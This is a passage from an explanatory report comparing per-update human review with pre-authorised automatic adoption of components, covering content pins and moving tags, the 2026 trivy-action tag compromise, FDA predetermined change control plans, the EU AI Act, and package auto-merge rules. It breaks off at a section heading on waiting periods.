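# Human review versus pre-authorised automatic adoption of AI system components

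## What it means to pin, review and pre-approve a component

An AI system consists of parts, and the organisation that runs it (the operator) usually makes only some of them. The model may come from one company, the code libraries from volunteers, and the connection to an issue tracker from another supplier. Each separately supplied part is a *component*. Suppliers keep changing their components after the operator has started using them, sometimes to add features and sometimes to close security holes, so the operator repeatedly has to decide whether to take the new version or stay on the old one.

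Operators have two basic ways to decide whether to adopt an update. In *human review*, a person examines that particular update and decides. With a *standing approval*, a person approves a rule once, and future updates that meet its conditions go into use without a new human decision. This is called *automatic adoption*. The choice is older than AI, and most of the tools for it come from ordinary software. But AI systems add some awkward components, including some written in plain English and some that never leave the supplier's computers.

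### A coding assistant and its parts

A coding assistant, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, is a program that reads a developer's files, answers questions about them and edits them. Suppose a small firm sets up Claude Code with four components.

The model is hosted, so it runs on the supplier's machines. The firm sends text and gets text back, but never holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The firm chooses a model by name. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists full names such as `claude-opus-5-5` and short aliases such as `opus`, which Anthropic points at newer models over time. An alias can also refer to different models on different services at the same time. On Anthropic's own service `opus` gives Opus 5.5, and on Microsoft Foundry it gives Opus 4.6.

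The package is a code library that its developers publish in a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript. The firm's project file lists it by name and version.

The tool server lets the assistant read and act on another system, such as the firm's database. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* describes the usual arrangement, which uses an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server can run as a process on the developer's own machine or, as Anthropic also documents, at a web address that somebody else controls. A connected server can change the list of tools it offers without disconnecting, by sending an MCP message called `list_changed`, which Anthropic says Claude Code supports.

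A plugin is a bundle that may hold tool servers, commands that run automatically at set moments, and skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a directory with an instruction file in natural language, plus optional scripts and reference material, which the assistant loads when a request calls for it. Changing a sentence in that file can alter the assistant's behaviour as much as changing a line of code. Li and colleagues also criticise how users consent to skills, because a single approval at installation grants authority that persists. Developers distribute plugins through marketplaces, catalogues that list each plugin and where to fetch it.

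### Hashes, pins and names that move

A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file's content. The same content always gives the same hash, and for practical purposes any change gives a different one. Git, the version-control program that many software projects use, stores everything under hashes. In an example from Git's handbook, a file containing "version 1" has a hash beginning 83baae61, and changing the 1 to a 2 gives a hash beginning 1f7a7a47.

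In Git, a "tree" lists the files in a directory together with their hashes. A "commit", which is a saved state of the whole project, records the hash of the top-level directory's tree, along with the author, the date, a message and the hash of the previous commit. Changing one byte in a file changes the file's hash, which changes the tree's hash, which changes the commit's hash. That last hash is the commit's forty-character identifier, so the identifier fixes the exact contents of every file in the project.

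A *content pin* identifies exact bytes by hash or commit identifier, so it no longer matches if the bytes change. A *moving reference* is a name, tag, version range or alias whose target someone can change. Notes from Princeton University describe Git as having a layer of objects named by their content and, above it, a layer that maps readable names to those objects. A version tag such as `v1` belongs to the upper layer, so the person who attached it to one commit can later attach it to another.

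The handbook's example project has a first commit, fdf4fc3, whose only file reads "version 1", and a second, cac0cab, whose copy of the file reads "version 2" and which has an extra file besides. Say the publisher tags the first commit `v1` and later moves the tag to the second. Two operators, one using the tag and one using the commit identifier, then get different things:

| What the operator's file refers to | Fetched before the move | Fetched after the move |
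|---|---|---|
| tag `v1` | "version 1" | "version 2" and an extra file |
| commit `fdf4fc3…` | "version 1" | "version 1" |

The publisher can move the tag with one command, without either operator editing anything. If the publisher deletes the old commit instead, the pinned operator's fetch fails but does not bring in unknown code.

Git's manual advises against moving a published tag, because two people may then both have a "version X" with different contents. It calls giving a corrected release a new name "the sane thing" and reusing the old name "the insane thing". Git also does not overwrite a tag that a user has already downloaded, but this does little to protect automated build jobs, which commonly start on a clean machine and download everything again.

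On 19 March 2026, someone with stolen credentials exploited this gap by moving 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action to malicious commits, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). (A technical passage on the same page gives the number as 75.) Trivy is Aqua's open-source security scanner, and trivy-action is a ready-made step that runs it in GitHub Actions, a service for automated build and test jobs from the code-hosting company GitHub. Jobs that named a version tag kept running with no sign that the code had changed. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) puts the exposure for trivy-action at about twelve hours.

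GitHub (2025) recommends commit pins for this reason, and lets administrators fail any job that uses an unpinned action. It has also introduced "immutable releases", whose tags nobody can change or delete. Such a tag is still a name, and its users rely on GitHub's promise not to move it. Aqua Security reports that GitHub's "Immutable" badge appeared next to the poisoned tags, and suggests that the attacker may have moved the tags before locking them. On the same page, Aqua also says that the badge does not stop anyone from moving a tag, yet credits the feature with saving the one tag that escaped. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the suggestion about timing is right, the feature worked as designed but kept the tags in their poisoned state.

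Content pins have limits. An Apache Beam bug report quotes older GitHub guidance that an attacker would need a "collision", two different contents with the same hash, to slip a backdoor under an existing commit pin. A more ordinary limit is that a pin covers only the bytes it names, not anything they fetch. Li and colleagues point out that a skill can direct the assistant to run a bundled script that downloads and runs code from the network. The skill's hash stays the same whatever code the script downloads. A firm cannot pin the content of a hosted model or a remote tool server at all, because it never receives the bytes. It can fix a name or an address, but must rely on the supplier for the content.

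Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* tells developers that they can "pin to a specific branch, tag, or commit", though only the commit is a content pin. A package's version can also be given as a range such as `^2.0.0`, which by npm's convention includes every later release below 3.0.0. Claude Code's behaviour is stricter than this wording suggests. If an entry gives both a tag and a commit, Claude Code uses the commit, and if it gives a hash for a downloadable archive, Claude Code refuses any file that does not match.

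### Why a pinned component cannot update itself

Suppose the firm's head of security writes a policy to "automatically update all pinned, trusted components." A pin identifies a component's exact bytes by their hash, and an update has different bytes and therefore a different hash. A component can't be updated and keep the same pin, so someone or something must replace the old hash with a new one, and the firm is trusting whoever or whatever picks it.

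Lullabot's *Always pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash* (2026), a decision record from a web-development agency, requires commit pins in response to an earlier attack in which a moved tag exposed users' secrets. It also gives a setting that makes Renovate, an update bot, rewrite the pinned hash whenever the tag moves, so anyone who can move the tag can get a new hash proposed. If such a bot had run during the twelve hours of the Trivy attack, with permission to merge its own changes, it could have copied a malicious commit's hash into the project's files as a valid content pin.

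A pin is still useful when a bot updates it. It keeps the component fixed between updates, records exactly what ran, and makes each update a visible change in the operator's own files. If a person reads that change before merging it, the update still gets human review, and the bot has only automated the edit. When the bot merges without a person, the pin records the version that the tag's owner chose.

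A rule for automatic adoption has to rely on something that can stay the same when the component's bytes change, often the publisher. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code leaves automatic plugin updates off by default for marketplaces other than Anthropic's own. This default depends on who issues an update, regardless of its contents. A rule can instead name a source, such as a branch of a repository, but the operator then has to trust everyone who can write to that branch. It can also require *provenance*, which is signed evidence of where, how and from what source someone built an artefact. Provenance ties the artefact to a build process but doesn't show that the source was harmless. Or the operator can test each new version and accept it if the results fall within agreed limits. This comes closest to checking what the operator cares about, but the tests cover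 only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

Rules often combine these, and may add a *waiting period*, a minimum age that a release must reach before automatic adoption. They may also require *re-approval*, a new human decision on an approved component that has changed, when an update goes beyond what the rule's author was willing to have adopted automatically. It is still necessary to state what the operator is relying on, and the phrase "pinned and trusted" does not specify this.

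### Approving things that do not exist yet

A reviewer can see the update they are deciding on. A standing approval is given before most of the updates it will cover have been written, so the person giving it approves a test instead. The test takes an item and some facts about it on the day it is checked, and returns yes or no.

Call everything that the rule would let in as written its *admitted set*, and everything that its author meant to let in the *intended set*. The admitted set can change from day to day while the rule stays the same, because new items appear and names acquire new targets. Write A(t) for the items that exist at time t and that the rule would then let in, and I(t) for those among the existing items that the author meant to let in. The dangerous part is

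A(t) \ I(t),

the items in the first set and not in the second. *Widening* is growth in this part. A publisher who issues ten good releases of the kind the author had in mind enlarges both sets equally, and nothing has widened. The opposite remainder, I(t) \ A(t), holds updates that the author wanted and the rule turns away. That is a cost too, and it can be a serious one when the rejected update is a security fix, but a person can still let such an item in by hand.

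Anthropic lets administrators restrict which models their staff may use by listing permitted names. An entry also matches later names that extend it by another segment, so `claude-fable-5` permits both Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. This suits an administrator who wanted the whole line of models, but if an administrator had tested Fable 5 and meant to permit only that, the release of 5.1 added an unexamined model without anyone editing the list. The documentation states the matching rule and offers a way to make each entry permit only the version it names. But the entry looks the same whichever the administrator intended, and people mostly don't record what they meant to permit, so this kind of widening is hard to find by rereading the rule.

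It comes about by four routes:

1. The text of the rule matches more than its author meant.
2. A name that the rule relies on comes to point to something else.
3. Another party who can add items to the admitted set adds bad ones, or an attacker takes that party over.
4. Someone edits the rule, or it collects exceptions.

The model list is an example of over-broad text. In the Trivy attack, an intruder took over the publisher's credentials and used them to move the names, so one incident can involve two routes. Someone other than a rule's author can also edit the rule, and the author may not notice. From version 2.1.257, for users who connect directly to Anthropic's service, Claude Code replaces a saved personal choice of `claude-fable-5` with the alias `fable`. Anthropic says that the program shows "(auto-updated)" once at startup and doesn't change project or organisation settings. The user's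 choice of one named model thus becomes standing approval of whatever `fable` refers to later.

### What each choice costs

Human review takes more time as the number of components grows. A firm with two hundred packages that each change once a month would face about ten reviews every working day. Delaying updates is also risky, because many of them repair known vulnerabilities. GitHub points to its update tool Dependabot as a way to find and replace vulnerable versions. A component under a content pin keeps its vulnerabilities until somebody moves the pin, and by then attackers may have learned from the published fix where to look. If a firm requires review of every update but lacks the staff to do it, old and vulnerable software stays in use.

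Automatic adoption removes the operator's review, which is the last chance for a person to notice a bad update. For some components, that review may be the only one. Li and colleagues find that the major community marketplaces for skills require no security review before publication, whereas OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT plugins had to pass automated and human checks.

Aqua Security's commercial version of Trivy lags behind the open-source one and takes in changes only after a security review. The company says the malicious release never entered it. That release was available for only about three hours, by GitHub's count, so the lag alone would probably have kept it out, and the episode is weak evidence that a reviewer would have recognised the malicious code. The value of review depends on how often reviewers catch malicious code, and a person who approves every update without reading it adds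 delay but provides no check.

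## The FDA's pre-authorised change plans for AI medical devices

US medical device regulation has a well-documented form of standing approval for AI updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and software that reads scans or monitors a patient's heartbeat can count as a device. Before selling a device, a manufacturer usually has to make a marketing submission. The most common kind is a 510(k), in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Premarket approval is a stricter route for the riskiest devices, and a De Novo request is for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate.

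The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer of a 510(k) device normally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for a hip implant, but the maker of an AI model may want to retrain it whenever enough new scans have come in, or when hospitals buy new scanners and its accuracy drops. A surgical society's white paper, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, warns that regulatory bottlenecks could keep such improvements from patients. Manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI.

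The FDA can authorise changes to a device in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer writes down which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Changes that follow the authorised plan need no new submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The agency reissued this guidance on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* by two lawyers, Brown and Szewczyk (2025). The guidance is not binding, and the plans are optional, so a manufacturer can still file a submission for each significant change.

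The FDA gives this standing approval, the manufacturer updates the device under it, and the hospital that runs the device accepts whatever updates the manufacturer makes. People still review most updates, because quality rules require the manufacturer to review, approve and document its design changes, but nobody outside the company does a new review of each one.

### What goes into a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind to raise accuracy, adding support for another make of scanner, and tuning for a subgroup of the patients for whom the device is already authorised. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. In general, the FDA also wants changes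 to stay within the device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, because it finds most changes to these indications difficult to assess in advance.

For each change on the list, the *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. The FDA suggests a table with one row per change and one column per step, so that a change with no test would have an empty cell.

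The manufacturer must put its acceptance criteria in the protocol before it has any results. It states what it will measure, which statistical tests it will run and what counts as a pass, and it commits to recording any failure it can't resolve and withholding the change. It may test again if an analysis traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the specifics of the plan. Retesting is sensible if, for example, a file was corrupt, but allowing it also gives a manufacturer with a disappointing result a reason to look for such a cause.

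Test data should represent the patients and settings the device is for. They must not have been used in training, and should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. The FDA also asks manufacturers to keep test data away from their developers and, if they plan to use the data repeatedly, to explain how they will avoid fitting the model to them. A team that tries ten versions on the same test set and keeps the best scorer has partly fitted the model to that set, even if it never trained on it.

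The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol deal with them. The manufacturer compares the unmodified device with versions that each contain one change. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

### Releasing an update and watching it in use

The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. When a change goes live, the manufacturer should update the labelling to describe the change, the device's current performance and the supporting data. The labelling should omit authorised changes that are not yet in the available version, since a doctor could otherwise rely on a feature that isn't there. The plan has a title and version number, which the FDA repeats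 in its authorisation letter so that both sides can later tell which text the agency approved.

The FDA leaves open whether hospitals get any say in an update. In an appendix of questions for manufacturers to consider, it asks whether users will be able to read the new labelling beforehand or opt out of the update, but a manufacturer may answer no.

The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they make changes under the plan, and by law it can require them to notify users or others if the device does not function as intended. In the appendix, it asks how the manufacturer will link adverse events to particular updates and detect a drop in performance in one group of patients. It mentions rollback only once, in the appendix's last question, which is whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". This is little guidance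 on reversing changes for a scheme meant to let them through. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* goes further and recommends staged roll-out, with rules set in advance for stopping or reversing an update.

The guidance also covers devices that update themselves, which the FDA calls continuous learning. A manufacturer has to state in the plan whether people or software will implement each change, whether every device will get the same change or each hospital its own, and roughly how often changes will be made. The FDA says only that it "will consider" plans for automatic changes, which it regards as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go and talk to the agency before filing. In all the guidance's worked examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the change itself.

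### A patient monitor, retrained twice

One of those examples is intensive care software that takes signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor. An AI model looks for patterns that occur when a patient starts to become unstable, and the software sounds an alarm if it finds them. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms while still detecting real emergencies.

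The plan has two conditions. The false-alarm rate must fall by a statistically significant amount, and sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the model catches, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA gives letters in place of numbers here, but says that a finished plan should have specific figures whenever possible. Suppose the original catches 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points, which puts the floor at 87. A score above 87 on the test isn't enough, because a lucky sample can flatter the model. The usual method is to compute a 95 per cent confidence interval for the new sensitivity and require

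L > s₀ − m,

where L is the interval's lower end, s₀ the original sensitivity and m the margin. If the retrained model catches 89.5 per cent of 1,000 test episodes, then L is about 87.6 and the model passes (treating the original 90 per cent as exact). The same score on only 200 episodes gives an L of about 85.3, and the model fails for lack of evidence. The FDA accordingly asks manufacturers how they will decide on the sample size.

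In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained model meets both conditions. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users, files the evidence in its own records and releases the new version without a submission.

In the second, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it also finds that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this. It can't do so under the plan, which has no method for testing predictions of a future state, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the FDA requires a new submission. One can see why. A doctor who hears that a patient is unstable has something to confirm at the bedside, whereas a doctor who hears that a patient will become unstable may start treatment on the strength of the forecast alone. (As summarised, the plan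 would have kept this version out anyway, since its false-alarm rate did not fall.)

Even a change on the list can fall outside the plan. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answers against which the model is scored) from the one in the protocol. The FDA also requires a new submission in this case, even if the results are good, because it agreed to the change only if it was measured as the protocol specified.

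Approving a change plan is stricter than approving a publisher or a version range, because the plan allows only changes that it describes, that are made by its prescribed methods, and that pass its tests. This is possible partly because the device does one job with a measurable right answer, which is much less true of a general-purpose model.

### Small changes that add up

A device could pass every test and still get steadily worse. Suppose the plan for the patient monitor compared each new version only with the one before it, using the same 3-point margin. Sensitivity could fall from 90 to 87 in the first update, to 84 in the second, and to 75 by the fifth, without any update exceeding the margin. The FDA would almost certainly not have agreed to a drop to 75 if the manufacturer had requested it at the start.

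Keeping a fixed point of comparison prevents this. The FDA asks manufacturers to test a modified device against both the original and the last modified version. In the patient monitor example, the margin is explicitly measured from the original, so the floor stays at 87 however many updates follow.

That is enough for the measures in the plan as long as the tests are right each time, but frequent updates create more chances for error. With the 95 per cent interval above, a model whose true sensitivity is exactly at the floor has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. If a manufacturer tested twenty such models, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40 per cent. Performance can also fall where nobody is measuring it, for instance in a group of patients too small to have much effect on the average. The FDA asks about high-risk subgroups for this reason.

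Different kinds of change can also interact. A manufacturer might retrain a model and also extend it to new X-ray machines, as in the FDA's example of software that checks the placement of feeding tubes. Even if each change is harmless alone, the retrained model may do badly on one of the new machines. The impact assessment should address such combinations, but the manufacturer writes it before retraining anything, so it is partly a forecast. Testing the whole device after each change, which the FDA also asks for where applicable, is a better check.

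The point of comparison can move when a device goes back to the FDA for some other reason. By law, competitors who use the device as a predicate must compare their product with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan, which stops a manufacturer's unreviewed updates from lowering the standard for everyone else. But once the FDA has cleared the updated device in a later submission, that version can serve as a predicate. The manufacturer has to summarise its earlier changes in that submission, and the FDA says it does not intend to re-examine whether changes made under the plan were adequate. If the updated version also becomes the "original" for the next plan, the new margin is measured from a baseline that already includes any decline within the old one.

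### Changing the plan itself

A manufacturer that wants to loosen its plan has to submit the new plan for FDA review, even if the device itself has not changed. The FDA treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics and expects that changing it will generally have a significant effect on safety or effectiveness.

This is the scheme's main guard against a maker widening its approved plan. Suppose the maker of the patient monitor wants to raise its margin from 3 points to 6. The edit changes one digit and affects no patient that day, but it allows worse models that the FDA never agreed to. If the maker could edit the plan without review, it could loosen the approval whenever it wanted, so the edit needs at least as much scrutiny as an individual update.

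The review can be quick. The FDA asks for a summary of the changes to the plan, with a tracked-changes version where practicable, and says it will focus on the parts of the device that have changed most. A 510(k) manufacturer may be able to file a shorter submission if well-established methods exist for evaluating the change. People compare the versions of the plan by reading them, whereas software can compare some machine-readable rules.

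In the webinar transcript *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials explained that a plan also applies only to the version of the device with which the FDA authorised it, and that a manufacturer should have only one authorised version of its plan. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it has to submit the modified device and establish the plan again. Otherwise a company could get a plan for a simple product, rebuild the product, and keep updating it under an approval written for the original product.

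A manufacturer can still interpret its existing plan broadly. It decides first whether a change fits the plan and, if it thinks so, documents its reasoning internally and goes ahead. "Additional smartphones with a suitable camera" could cover two models or two hundred, depending on how carefully the plan defines "suitable". The FDA may learn of a wrong decision only through an inspection, a later submission or an injury to a patient. It can impose serious penalties, including seizing the devices, and it invites manufacturers to ask when they are unsure. Its best protection is still to insist on specific wording before it authorises the plan.

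### How many plans there are, and what the public can see

Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4 per cent, the earliest from the third quarter of 2023, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

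Radiology accounts for most of the plans. The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which uses FDA data up to April 2026, counts 34 radiology AI devices with plans. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025. The planned changes were mostly retraining, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. The preprint also counts 170 devices with plans across all fields of medicine. This does not conflict with the figure of 43, because the 2022 law also lets makers propose plans for devices without AI.

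The FDA asks for a public summary of each plan, without trade secrets, and the summaries vary widely. Dabek and colleagues checked for a list of modifications, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment. They found all four for 72 per cent of the 43 plans, so about twelve had at least one missing. In the radiology preprint, documentation scores covered the full range from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the researchers resolved the discrepancy by hand.

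The radiology preprint found no mention in the public summaries of continuous performance monitoring, or of a level of drift at which the manufacturer would have to retrain the model. The full plans, which FDA reviewers see, may include these controls, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device that will change after purchase can see only the public summary. The preprint recommends that the FDA make standard reporting of such controls a condition of authorisation.

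### Is the scheme too tight or too loose?

Some critics think the plans allow too little. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) point out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate them. They add that the flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. One author works for Philips, which makes medical devices, but the point is valid regardless. For example, the maker of the intensive-care software that learned to predict instability did not anticipate that change, so it has to go back to the FDA.

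An approval given in advance can't responsibly cover changes nobody has thought of. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise states that the 2025 guidance does not give "blanket permission" for autonomous learning or new uses. Widening the plans to cover unforeseen changes would remove the specificity that makes them safe. Keeping them specific delays some good updates, but manufacturers can still seek approval for those through the ordinary route.

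The complaint that the scheme is too loose after release is harder to answer. A model that misses slightly more tumours each year produces no single event that anyone would report, so *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's adverse-event database can't capture gradual degradation. Testing each update before release does not solve this, because the patients and scanners can change while the software stays the same. The FDA has begun to respond with 2025 draft guidance on AI devices that, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, discusses monitoring plans to detect such drift. Monitoring costs money, however, and Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, would reserve AI-specific surveillance for devices whose output is unpredictable and whose errors could cause meaningful harm. That seems a reasonable way to set priorities, but it would still leave many devices with plans under surveillance,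 because a diagnostic model that its maker retrains regularly will often meet both conditions.

There is very little evidence about the plans' results. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers, but counts of plans and summaries can't show whether patients do better or worse under the plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one real update, to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The manufacturer had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly identified) as for the original device. It also had to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and to check that subgroups did no worse than under the previous version. The plan did constrain the update, but one case isn't enough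 to judge the scheme.

### The European version

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea in much less detail. Providers of high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices, must put them through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

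*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about planned changes, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model available. A provider might write only "periodic retraining to maintain or improve accuracy", or name the data, the performance measures and the minimum value for each measure. The vaguer wording would allow nearly any retrained model, including some that the assessor would have refused. The FDA's guidance firmly steers manufacturers towards the more detailed description. Until the EU has equivalent guidance, much will depend on the individual assessor.

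Medical devices also come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own test for significant changes. A manufacturer could therefore plan a change properly under the AI Act and still need a new assessment under device law. Freyer and colleagues report that the burden of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices with static models. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the device rules. The proposal was still going through the legislature in late August 2026. Freyer and colleagues support the proposal, but want guidance on how to implement the plans and on when a change outside one should trigger reassessment.

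The EU has also delayed parts of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). Freyer and colleagues confirm that the August 2028 date applies to medical devices. The Commission also has until August 2027 to decide where it can limit the Act's requirements because existing device law already protects patients well enough, so manufacturers drafting their first European change plans don't yet know exactly which rules those plans must satisfy.

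## Package updates: human review, automatic merging and waiting periods

A device maker's change plan describes the maker's future updates, but publishers of public software packages give the firms that use them no such plan. A firm's rules for automatically adopting updates therefore have to rely on cruder information, such as the version number, the firm's own test results and the age of the release. During 2026, attackers published malicious versions of several packages that AI developers use. Researchers recorded the timing of some of these attacks to the minute, so it is possible to work out which malicious versions each kind of rule would have let in.

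### From a new release to a merged update

A project's manifest file lists the packages the project needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. Version numbers conventionally have three parts: major, minor and patch. A publisher raises the major number for changes that may break existing users' code, the minor number for new features and the patch number for small fixes. npm's `^` ranges are narrower below version 1.0. For example, `^0.5.0` accepts every later 0.5 release but not 0.6.0.

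If the installer picked the newest version in the range, two developers who installed the project on different days could get different code. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in the project, including the packages that other packages need, and usually a hash of each. As long as the installer follows the lock file, a new release changes nothing until a person or a program edits that file. Without a lock file, the range itself is a broad standing approval. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that most projects' ranges accept compatible new releases automatically.

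GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, checks for new releases on a schedule, often daily. When it finds one, it edits the manifest or lock file in a separate copy of the project and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge those edits into the main copy. The project's automated tests then run on the proposal.

A reviewer sees the edits, the test results and usually the publisher's release notes. For an update from 1.26.0 to 1.26.1, the edits may be just a new version number and a new hash. The package's new code isn't in the pull request, so to read it the reviewer has to visit the publisher's repository, or download both versions of the package and compare them.

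Comparing the packages takes longer than reading the repository, but the repository's code may differ from what was published. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) checked packages from four registries against their source repositories and found that 20.1 per cent of updates contained at least one file it could not trace to the source. Many such files are probably harmless by-products of building the package. But in May 2026 someone published three malicious versions of durabletask, a Python package from Microsoft, without changing Microsoft's repository. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* points out that the package's page still linked to that repository, so a reviewer who followed the link would have found only clean code.

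An automatic-merge rule accepts updates that meet set conditions, without human review. A typical rule merges a pull request if Dependabot opened it, the update is a minor or patch release, and the tests pass. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects and found that about one in seven had used GitHub's built-in automatic merging on at least one Dependabot pull request. That figure excludes merges by outside tools, which accounted for about 8 per cent of Dependabot's pull requests in an earlier count.

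Version numbers and tests offer little protection against an attacker. Anyone who steals a publisher's credentials can choose the version number. The malicious releases of the packages durabletask, agent-framework and Tensorlake all had patch numbers, so a rule limited to patches would have accepted them. Tests check whether software still works, and the agent-framework malware left the framework working normally.

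Testing an update is also risky, because the test job has to install the package first. Tensorlake's malware ran during installation, and agent-framework's ran whenever Python started. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that "by the time anyone checks it, the code has already run" (*Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*). Rejecting the pull request then protects the main copy of the project but not the machine that ran the tests, so the firm also has to keep passwords and access tokens away from the test job.

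### How well people review

Studies of code review rarely record whether a reviewer opened a new package version before approving it, but they do give some idea of how much review updates receive, starting with review by the package's own developers. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* found that just over half of the updates it examined had been only partly reviewed, and that only 9.0 per cent of packages had full review for every update in the data. A firm that reads its updates may therefore be the first, apart from the author, to look at some of the code.

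Few firms seem to be looking for malicious code, though. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin in which developers worried mainly about updates breaking their project, understanding what an update would do, and the work of moving to it. The developers merged only about a third of automated update requests. They may have carefully rejected the rest, or just ignored them.

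The most detailed recent evidence on reviewers under pressure is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew by half while the total volume tripled, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

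As a result, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Yet the company's rough measures of quality barely moved. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He et al. describe as essentially flat, although the share left unmerged rose by two-thirds. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the fortnight after merging AI-written code.

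The data don't establish that much of the lost reviewing was unnecessary. A merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the people and tools deciding what to merge have become more lenient. Developers undo a change only after noticing something wrong with it, so they would have no reason to undo one that steals credentials but leaves the software working. The company also never tried going without review, since AI reviewers may have caught some of what people missed. He and colleagues claim only evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they exclude pull requests opened by bots, including all of Dependabot's updates.

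A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it, since a correct one-line edit needs no comment. But commented reviews fell when the load doubled, which suggests that under a policy of "a human approves every update", reviewers can keep approving updates while reading less of them.

Other projects look better. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in the median project, almost no pull requests went in without review. Projects that skipped reviews of AI agents' work did so far more often for tests (69 per cent) than for bug fixes (25 per cent), apparently because they judged tests less risky. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in the repositories of 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower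 for those with traces. Weighting by contributor removes this gap, but human comments per thousand lines of code also fell.

### Who uses waiting periods, and why seven days

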